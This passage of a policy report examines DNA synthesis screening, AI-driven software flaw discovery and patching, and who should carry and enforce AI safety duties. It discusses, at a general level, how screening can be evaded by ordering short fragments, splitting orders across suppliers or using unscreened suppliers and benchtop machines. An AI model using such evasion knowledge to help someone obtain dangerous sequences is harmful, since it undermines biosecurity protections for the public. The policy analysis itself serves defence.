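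On fragments of 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. Two did about as well as they did on full sequences. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the updated tools would still probably catch someone who redesigned a protein and also ordered it in pieces. Several of these researchers work for companies that sell screening software or DNA, but they also report where the tools fail.

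This result may not last, because comparing orders with a list of dangerous sequences will stop being useful if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a sequence does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues say no such system is ready for use. For short fragments, they expect that suppliers will need other evidence, such as who the customer is and what else they have ordered.

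IFP considers the evasion of screening software less urgent than it sounds, because an attacker can order from a supplier that doesn't use any.

### Who screens voluntarily

Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to follow a common screening protocol. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that the protocol closely follows voluntary guidance from the US health department.

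An older estimate from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, put the members' share of the world market at about 80%. But the number of companies that screen matters more than their market share, because an attacker can choose which company to order from. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the others may screen without saying so.

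Consortium membership does not guarantee adequate screening either. Zakaria and colleagues cite an undercover test in which 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members, shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to a fictitious organisation. IFP calls the test's method "hotly debated", but says that unpublished studies, including one its authors worked on, also found screening inadequate.

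The reason is partly economic. A supplier that screens pays for the checks and may lose customers to faster, cheaper competitors, while the benefit goes to the public.

### The American policy of November 2026

In 2024 the US government required recipients of research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that said they followed a federal screening framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the new policy did not appear until 5 November 2026.

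Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy nucleic acids, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what a supplier must do to qualify:

- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, has verified;
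- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The biggest change is that suppliers can no longer just attest to their own compliance. NIST will test the screening software, maintain the list of sequences of concern and send suppliers disguised test orders. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

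Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王 [Wang], 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. NTI points out that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

The policy also doesn't cover anyone without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens is done without it. An individual planning an attack is even less likely to have a federal grant. The policy can affect such a person only if suppliers find it simpler to screen all their customers than to identify the federally funded ones.

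### Bills and foreign rules

Only legislation can bind the whole American market. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders. It would also establish audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and aim for a law early in the next Congress.

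Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare the rules abroad, which are mostly voluntary or unfinished.

| Place | Measure | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2026 policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and through them their suppliers | Full effect in October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741 | All suppliers selling to American customers | Bill before Congress |
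| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell nucleic acids in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | 2024 screening guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled over its rules on genetic modification |
| China | No national rule | Nobody, though BGI and some other large suppliers belong to the consortium | None |

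The European proposal has the heaviest penalties, at up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. But American rules could have more influence abroad, because American customers buy an estimated 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

### How much partial coverage helps

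Any set of national laws will leave out some suppliers. IFP argues that screening can still work if about 80% of suppliers do it, because attackers who are refused may give up, or the police may find them. IFP bases this on a model of an attacker who tries one supplier after another.

A simplified version of that model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the attacker picks suppliers at random, a share *c* of suppliers screen, and screening catches a dangerous order with probability *e*. Each attempt then succeeds with probability *p* = 1 − *ce*. After each refusal, there is a probability *q* that the attacker gives up or the police step in. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventually getting the material is *p* / (*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)). With *e* at 90%, the results are:

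| Suppliers that screen | Attacker's chance if *q* is 50% | Attacker's chance if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 60% | 63% | 89% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% |
| 100% | 18% | 53% |

The values of *q* are only assumptions, but the pattern supports IFP's claim that a few more suppliers volunteering to screen would make little difference and that governments need to make screening compulsory. It also suggests that a duty to report may be as important as the duty to screen, because an attacker can keep trying if suppliers turn suspicious customers away without telling anyone. A goal of 80% coverage looks modest, since the attacker's chances keep falling sharply above that level.

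IFP adds that attackers should not be able to tell which suppliers screen, and compares this with LoJack, a radio tracker hidden in cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had LoJack, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a terrorist may need to succeed only once, while a car thief takes the risk again with every car.

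The new US policy conflicts with this advice. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Honest researchers need such a list to comply, but it also shows which companies have not qualified. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove the conflict.

### Split orders and benchtop machines

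A customer can also divide an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised this as a weakness of the November policy. The problem resembles that of a training run split among cloud providers, and the proposed remedy is similar. Suppliers would compare suspicious orders through a clearinghouse, and early work on one has begun. It would need the cooperation of competitors in many countries, some of which distrust each other, and customers may not want their unpublished research in a shared database. Short fragments make the task harder because their purpose is harder to identify, and up to five times as many companies make them as make gene-length DNA.

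Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends building tamper-resistant screening into them. The November policy has a similar requirement for machines bought with federal research money. They must not run any job that verified screening software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST approves. The European proposal would also require screening functions in these machines.

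As with locks on AI chips, the rule affects only new equipment. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages trade-ins and buy-backs for these but doesn't require them. The problem is still much smaller than with chips. IFP says that few machines are in use and that they can still make only limited lengths of DNA, so manufacturers have time to add controls before the machines become more capable. IFP also says that nobody works full-time on securing the machines.

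### Costs and false alarms

Comparing sequences is cheap, and several tools are free. Checking customers costs more because someone has to look up their publications, their employers and whether they are under sanctions. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210. On a $70 order, the human check would add 20% to the price and the AI-assisted one less than 2%. The cost per order is lower for regular customers, whom a supplier needs to check only occasionally.

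The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe, a research institute, estimated that compulsory screening in the United Kingdom would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, and a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. These figures imply costs of about £60 million a year. The costs are fairly predictable, but the benefits depend on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how far screening reduces that chance. Nobody can measure either with confidence.

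False alarms are another drawback, and there is no good estimate of how often they occur across the industry. Because dangerous orders are rare, even accurate software will mostly flag harmless ones. If one order in 100,000 were dangerous and the software wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, staff would review about 1,000 harmless orders for each dangerous one. Each review can delay an experiment, and researchers who study dangerous pathogens would face most of the delays. One proposal would let them prove their legitimacy once and use the same credential with every supplier.

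Small suppliers have fewer staff to handle these reviews. Mehta and Hopkins warn that strict rules could therefore entrench large companies. They suggest that clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services would reduce this risk, since a small firm could buy the service instead of building its own.

### Why support is unusually broad

Many DNA suppliers have asked for regulation, whereas chipmakers fought the Chip Security Act and open-weight developers resist limits on releases. Suppliers that already screen orders would lose little and would no longer have to compete with companies that don't. Republicans and Democrats have both sponsored bills, and both the Biden and Trump administrations adopted screening policies.

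Screening also burdens honest users less than most other proposals do. A supplier has to read a sequence to make it, so the company learns little new from the check, although reports and eight years of records create a new privacy risk. Screening restricts dangerous orders, which most customers never place, whereas a limit on a language model takes an ability away from everyone who uses it.

Another reason for AI companies to support screening is that other companies would pay for it. Screening might also help AI companies argue against limits on their own models. These incentives are a reason to be careful about treating screening as a substitute for those limits, but they don't weaken the case for screening.

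### Biological risks that remain

Screening would probably do most to stop individuals and small groups without special connections, because they would have to buy DNA from a company. A state can make its own DNA or order it through a genuine research institute. Individuals and small groups without such connections are also the people AI advice would help most.

Anyone who already has a live pathogen also needs much less synthetic DNA, or none. IFP calls live pathogens a "comparably important chokepoint", since modifying an existing virus is far easier than building one. Gronvall notes that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Preventing misuse of these methods would require controls on pathogen collections and on laboratories that do experiments for paying customers.

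*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* adds that someone could in theory build a harmful sequence that today's lists would miss because it does not come from any known pathogen. Screening orders also cannot prevent a natural pandemic or a laboratory accident. Gronvall therefore wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate.

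## Protecting software from attackers who use AI

Screening DNA orders protects people no matter which AI model, if any, advised the customer. Some researchers think AI policy should rely mainly on protections like this, because they expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do. Software is a good test of that view because AI can already find flaws in it and help repair them, and there is public data on how many of those flaws get repaired.

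### The case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and that resilience should be the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. Restricting capable models to a few organisations would need the cooperation of every developer able to build one, and a single leak could defeat the policy. A model also has too little information about its users to be the main defence. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money), but an email filter can check the sender and the links. The paper also argues that drastic restrictions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

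Bernardi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that as a given AI capability becomes cheaper to build, more developers can offer it, and limiting who has it becomes harder. They therefore want society to reduce the harm that a capability does once it has spread. For attacks on hospital computers, this could mean deterring hackers, repairing software and keeping backups. They describe a cycle in which a society identifies the risks, assesses possible responses, carries out the best ones and measures whether they worked. They define resilience as the capacity to keep running this cycle.

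Narayanan and Kapoor mostly want resilience instead of limits on access to models, while Bernardi and colleagues want it alongside them. Neither position has much of a track record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested", and a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concedes that governments have been reluctant to invest in them.

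### From discovery to installation

Repairing a software flaw usually goes as follows:

1. A person or an AI model finds the flaw and tells the software's maintainer privately.
2. The maintainer writes a fix, called a patch, and releases it.
3. Users install the patch, often after testing that it doesn't break anything.
4. Attackers compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw was, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch.

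By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Attackers may also find the flaw before there is a patch.

AI has made it much faster to find flaws and build attacks. It can draft patches too, but installing one still means interrupting a working system, and most of the danger can lie in that last delay. Suppose 100,000 servers have the same flaw, the patch is ready after 14 days, and half of the remaining servers install it every 30 days. Three months after the patch, 12,500 servers are still vulnerable. Adding up the days that each server spends exposed gives a measure of the opportunity for attackers:

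| Case | Days until the patch | Days for half the remaining servers to install it | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14 | 30 | 5.7 million server-days |
| Patch written twice as fast | 7 | 30 | 5.0 million server-days |
| Patch installed twice as fast | 14 | 15 | 3.6 million server-days |

Writing the patch twice as fast cuts exposure by about 12%, and installing it twice as fast cuts it by about 38%. The installation rates are invented, and the model assumes that every server eventually gets the patch. If 5,000 servers never get it, they add 1.8 million server-days of exposure each year.

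Defenders fared worse in a real case in October 2026. PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, had two critical flaws that let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first known attempt to exploit them came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day the patches were released working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch, and how to tell that it had installed.

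Arghire describes mass activity soon after the release, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* is less alarming. Attackers may have scanned far more servers than they broke into, or the hurried worldwide patching may have worked.

### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld from general release. Johnston (2026), in *Project Glasswing and Cybersecurity*, counts 12 named launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and Cisco. By 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

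OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved users more help with security work than the public gets. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced the first members, including large companies, independent researchers and teams that secure open-source software. Members still may not create malware, steal data or test systems without permission. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI also promises $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

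Both programmes could leave out the organisations that most need help, such as small hospitals, which are unlikely partners for an AI company. These hospitals do benefit indirectly when Microsoft repairs Windows. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also begun to let approved security companies use its model in the products they sell. This could make the model available to customers too small to join the programmes themselves.

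These programmes are voluntary. No law required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview or share it with defenders, and each company decides who counts as a defender.

### How many flaws get fixed

The clearest figures come from Anthropic's scans of open-source projects. The company keeps a public dashboard showing what happens to the flaws it reports. Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security discussions, quoted the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

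| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled between the two dates, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic reported between six and seven new flaws for each one that maintainers patched. Maintainers patched about three a day, and at that rate clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The backlog also excludes most of the possible flaws the models have found. By November the models had flagged 37,966, of which outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376.

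These figures need careful reading because some flaws were reported only days before the count, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and a flaw counts as "patched" once a patch is released, even if users have not installed it. Three of the totals also fell between October and November because Anthropic had counted many duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

Not all the flaws are dangerous, either. The security firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers don't think worth fixing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity, whose employer sells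 data on software flaws, also found that Anthropic's detailed ledger showed 202 fixed flaws when its dashboard showed 421. The security expert Bruce Schneier had found "something fishy" in the earlier figures and called the project a "fantastic PR move" (Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

Independent data support the claim that the discovery of software flaws has sped up. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws published by 21 large software organisations and found more than 3.5 times as many in June 2026 as in the highest month before Mythos Preview, though part of the rise may come from more people looking.

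Companies have been patching flaws much faster than volunteers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code with paid staff. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who were already receiving many worthless AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, but that average excludes flaws that haven't been patched yet.

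In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting patches installed. The November figures suggest that this is the right priority and that the shift is far from complete.

### Proving that code cannot crash

Patching removes one flaw at a time, and the next model may find more. Formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, could rule out a whole class of flaws at once. It used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse) and found bugs that had gone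 unnoticed for years.

The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can't try every input, since ten bytes alone have about 10^24 possible values, but a proof can cover them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 such tests that the compiled program would finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes.

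This is a major advance, because memory errors cause about 70% of security flaws, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*. But the proofs have several limits:

- They cover only the parts of a library that the fuzz tests use.
- They assume a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, while most servers and phones use other processors. Repairs to the source code help on every machine, but the proofs themselves don't carry over automatically.
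- They apply to one version of the code, so a later change may need a new proof.
- They do not show that the program does the right thing.

That last limit leaves out some of the worst flaws. Anthropic's dashboard lists one in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let outsiders gain administrator powers without a password, and one in the cryptography library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge the certificate proving a website's identity. Neither flaw has to crash the program. Ruling them out would require a precise statement of who may log in or what makes a certificate valid. Such a statement is easier to write than a rule against helping terrorists, but someone has to write one for each program.

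### Old equipment and hurried patches

Many organisations would benefit slowly, if at all, from better software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations". They rely heavily on old software and have too few security staff. Formal verification may be realistic for a well-equipped company, but it does not help a clinic whose scanner runs on an operating system that nobody updates. The clinic can disconnect the scanner from the internet, require a second proof of identity at login and keep records that reveal an intrusion. These measures work even if the scanner is never patched, though someone has to set them up.

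Patching quickly can also disrupt systems. On 17 November 2026 a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down, and the agency closed its headquarters to most employees that evening. The NSA blamed "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, denied there had been a cyberattack and said such failures happen when institutions take systems down to patch them (ABC News, 2026, *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*). He added that AI had increased the ability to find flaws. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

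Clayton linked the outage to patches for PHP, and *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites an unnamed source who confirmed the link. But nobody has established whether AI found the PHP flaw. Microsoft, Apple, a large bank and the aviation authority had outages in the same week, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio said each had a different cause, so it would be a mistake to blame all of them on AI.

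Administrators still face pressure to patch. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report that Microsoft's October update repaired about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. An administrator can test each patch thoroughly and leave the system exposed for longer, or install it at once and risk breaking the system. A hospital may reasonably worry more about a failed update than about an attack that might never happen.

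### Legal duties on software makers

Buyers can rarely judge how secure a program is, and when they are attacked, its maker doesn't bear most of the cost. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that incentives are often misaligned with long-term resilience. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, the broadest attempt to correct this, applies to companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU, wherever they are based.

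Since 11 September 2026, these companies have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when companies will have to design their products securely, repair flaws without delay, and provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. National authorities can order unsafe products off the market, and fines reach €15 million or 2.5% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

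The Act addresses part of the maintainer problem. It exempts volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose, and foundations that support such code have lighter duties and face no fines. But a company that builds open-source code into its product is responsible for the result. It must tell the maintainer about any flaw it finds in that code and share any fix it writes. This moves some of the work from volunteers to the businesses that profit from their code, but it doesn't require anyone to pay the volunteers.

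Old equipment remains a problem because the Act's main duties apply only to products sold from December 2027 or substantially changed after that, although the reporting duty also covers products already on the market. The Act also can't make customers install updates, though it requires automatic updates by default where appropriate. Users will probably pay somewhat more for products, and small manufacturers may leave the market or stop offering cheap devices.

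### How long the lead lasts

Defenders lose their head start when open-weight models catch up, which has so far taken months. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 appeared and seven months after the first Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview.

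At the start of that month, 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. Many are minor, and an attacker with the Moonshot model may not find the same ones. But seven months was too short for volunteers to fix them all, let alone for users to install the patches. The lead could also end sooner if someone stole a restricted model's weights or a partner's employee misused the model.

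Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the rise in newly published flaws to take a long time to level off. Each stronger model may find flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders would need a new head start with each generation.

### Whether hardening can replace limits on access

Hardening software protects better against some attackers than others. An individual or an ordinary criminal group often uses known flaws, and patching quickly stops most of those attacks, even if nobody identifies the attacker. A well-funded criminal group can search for unknown flaws or attack organisations that patch slowly. A state can do both, and can also bribe an employee or plant a flaw in the software before anyone buys it. Patches also don't stop a person from giving a password to a convincing caller, and AI makes such calls easier to fake.

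The experience of 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor on one important point, because restricted models, or at least their abilities, spread within months. No American limit on access would have stopped Moonshot from publishing its weights. Restrictions also keep strong tools from defenders whom the AI companies haven't approved. If policy had relied on restrictions alone, the same software flaws would still have been there in November.

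This evidence gives less support to the idea that hardening could have worked without limits on access. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have had it before Mozilla and the Glasswing partners could fix their most serious flaws. Companies with paid security teams used the delay well, and their products protect a very large number of people. For the near future, hardening depends partly on the time that limits on access give defenders, as Bernardi and colleagues' combination of the two would suggest.

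Open-source maintainers would need more than extra time, because reports of flaws arrive several times faster than patches. Governments could shorten the period of danger by paying maintainers, funding the review of reported flaws and helping hospitals replace equipment that can no longer receive updates. These measures would be worth their cost even if AI progress stopped, and they don't require any developer, at home or in China, to withhold a model.

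## Who should carry the duties, and who could enforce them

A safety rule has to name the companies that must comply and a body that can enforce it. Choosing the companies is hard because a duty on one can lead another to do less. The choice of enforcer matters just as much, because even a well-designed duty achieves little if the agency has few inspectors or no power over companies abroad.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

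Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to study this problem. Their game has two players. A developer makes a general-purpose model, and a downstream firm adapts it for a particular market, such as software that summarises doctors' notes. The game runs as follows:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both players.
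2. The players agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The developer decides how safe to make the model and pays for that work.
4. The downstream firm decides how much safety to add and pays for that.
5. The product goes on sale, and the players divide the revenue.

Either player can walk away, and then both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Call the developer's level *a* and the final level *s*. Revenue equals *s*, because safer products sell better. Each player's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each improvement costs more than the last. If the developer's share of revenue is *d*, the profits are:

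Developer: *ds* − *a*²

Downstream firm: (1 − *d*)*s* − (*s* − *a*)²

With no rule and equal shares, each player adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. Suppose the regulator then requires the downstream firm to reach 0.49, slightly below the product's current level. The developer knows that the downstream firm must meet this requirement even if the developer contributes nothing, so it can stop spending on safety and lose almost no revenue. The downstream firm does all the safety work, still makes a tiny profit and stays in business, and the product ends up slightly less safe than before.

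The table applies the formulas to four cases, with revenue shared equally.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by downstream firm | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Downstream firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Downstream firm must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
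| Developer must reach 0.5 and downstream firm 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is trivial, but a minimum of 0.38 would lower safety to 0.38, almost a quarter below the level without any rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type where both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak rule on the downstream company lowers safety. A rule is weak if its minimum is below what the companies would have reached anyway.

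A strict rule on the downstream firm alone raises safety, but the developer takes nearly all the benefit. With rules on both, the product is just as safe, and both companies earn more than they would with no rule. They can't get this result by promising it, because the downstream firm acts last and, once the developer has paid for its share of the work, earns more by doing less than it promised. A legal minimum removes that temptation, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

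In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer explains the limits of the model. The model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether a government should use audits, taxes or liability. It also assumes that the regulator catches every violation and that customers pay for safety. For rules against misuse, its largest omission is players who want to cause harm. A person who uploads an uncensored AI model isn't trying to sell a safer product. A developer that gives its weights away may get no share of later revenue, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

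Cloud providers and DNA suppliers don't fit the role of the downstream firm either, but regulating them could have a similar effect. If every DNA supplier had to screen its orders, an AI company might spend less on keeping its models from giving dangerous biological advice. Governments can guard against this by adding duties for other companies without reducing the developer's own.

### Liability for distributors

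A law can make companies pay for harm and let them work out how to prevent it, instead of prescribing safety measures. Different companies control different layers of an AI product, from the chips it runs on to the records of what it did, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that each company should be liable for the layers it controls. A contract that names a downstream company as the product's owner should not make it responsible for layers it can't change. European law already partly does this, since makers of defective components and software can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. In the United States, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* is testing how well older laws, written for human conduct, apply to harm from models and AI agents.

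The main reason for extending liability to distributors, such as hosting platforms, app stores and companies that sell access to models, is that they are easier to find and sue than an anonymous uploader. Many American states already let an injured customer sue the shop that sold a defective product, partly because the manufacturer may be out of reach. Gomes would extend liability to platforms that host models running outside verified hardware, and lists proposals to make cloud providers liable if they fail to check their customers. Gomes argues that the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to act that technical safeguards alone do not.

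One argument against placing duties on distributors is that they may know too little to carry them out. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes research by Cobbe and colleagues on the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can't see its own supply chain, which is usually just past its contractual partners. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users know best what they will do with a model but may not know its flaws, while the firms that adapt it are often smaller and less technically skilled than its developer. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, add that AI supply chains lack the separate parts and backups that help other industries isolate a fault. Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and could not test them all for dangerous abilities.

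A victim would also have to prove that the attacker used a copy from that distributor, and a court may decide that the attacker's crime was the real cause of the harm. American law protects websites from most claims over what their users post, but courts have not settled whether this protection covers model weights. Distributors that face liability may remove lawful models to be safe. As Gomes acknowledges, liability does little about people who share or misuse models without a commercial motive.

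Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a hosting platform worth $100 million has a 1% chance of contributing to $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the platform's own expected loss is only $1 million, so it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention.

These objections are much weaker against a distributor that advertises a model's harmful ability, or that keeps distributing a model after receiving specific evidence that it is dangerous. If liability were limited to such cases, platforms would not have to judge every upload in advance and ordinary open-source projects would not be liable, though some victims would go uncompensated.

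### Comparing the enforcers

No single body has the legal power, technical skill and international reach to enforce all the duties proposed in the seven cases.

| Enforcer | Legal power | Expertise and staff | Reach abroad | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Licences, records and checks for controlled chips | Strong on exports, overstretched | Wide, because its rules stay with the chip | Fines and loss of supply; prosecutors can seek prison |
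| EU AI Office | Can demand information and evaluate general-purpose models | Specialised but small | Developers that offer models in the EU | Fines and removal from the market |
| National authorities in the EU | Can inspect AI applications and connected devices | Varies by country | Products sold in the EU | Fines and product withdrawals |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices | Strong on consumer protection, less so on AI | Limited without American assets or partners | Court orders and some fines |
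| State attorneys general | Can enforce state AI and consumer laws | Experienced litigators, few AI specialists | Companies that do business in the state | Fines and court orders |
| AI security institutes | Usually none; developers cooperate voluntarily | Very strong on testing models | By invitation or agreement | None |
| Courts | Can order damages, evidence and changes in conduct | Depend on expert witnesses | Weak without local assets | Damages and injunctions |
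| Insurers | Only what the insurance contract allows | Strong on pricing familiar risks | Follows the customer | Higher prices or refusal of cover |
| Standards bodies | None unless a law or contract adopts the standard | Mostly experts from industry | International | None |

### The agency that tracks chips

BIS has the broadest reach because, in a phrase that Avellar and Grunewald quote, "the law follows the goods". It can fine a foreign reseller without another government's help, but it usually needs cooperation abroad to collect the money or get access to company records.

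Funded positions at BIS grew slowly, from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO also found that the agency had no long-term workforce plan. For the 2027 financial year, the administration asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions. Torres (2026), a trade lawyer, reports that Congress had provided $235 million for 2026. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents and 38 specialised engineers, who would help decide on licences and testify in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Accounts differ on how much of the request is for enforcement. Torres puts it at about $255 million, while another Torres Trade Law analysis describes a rise from $122 million to $301 million.

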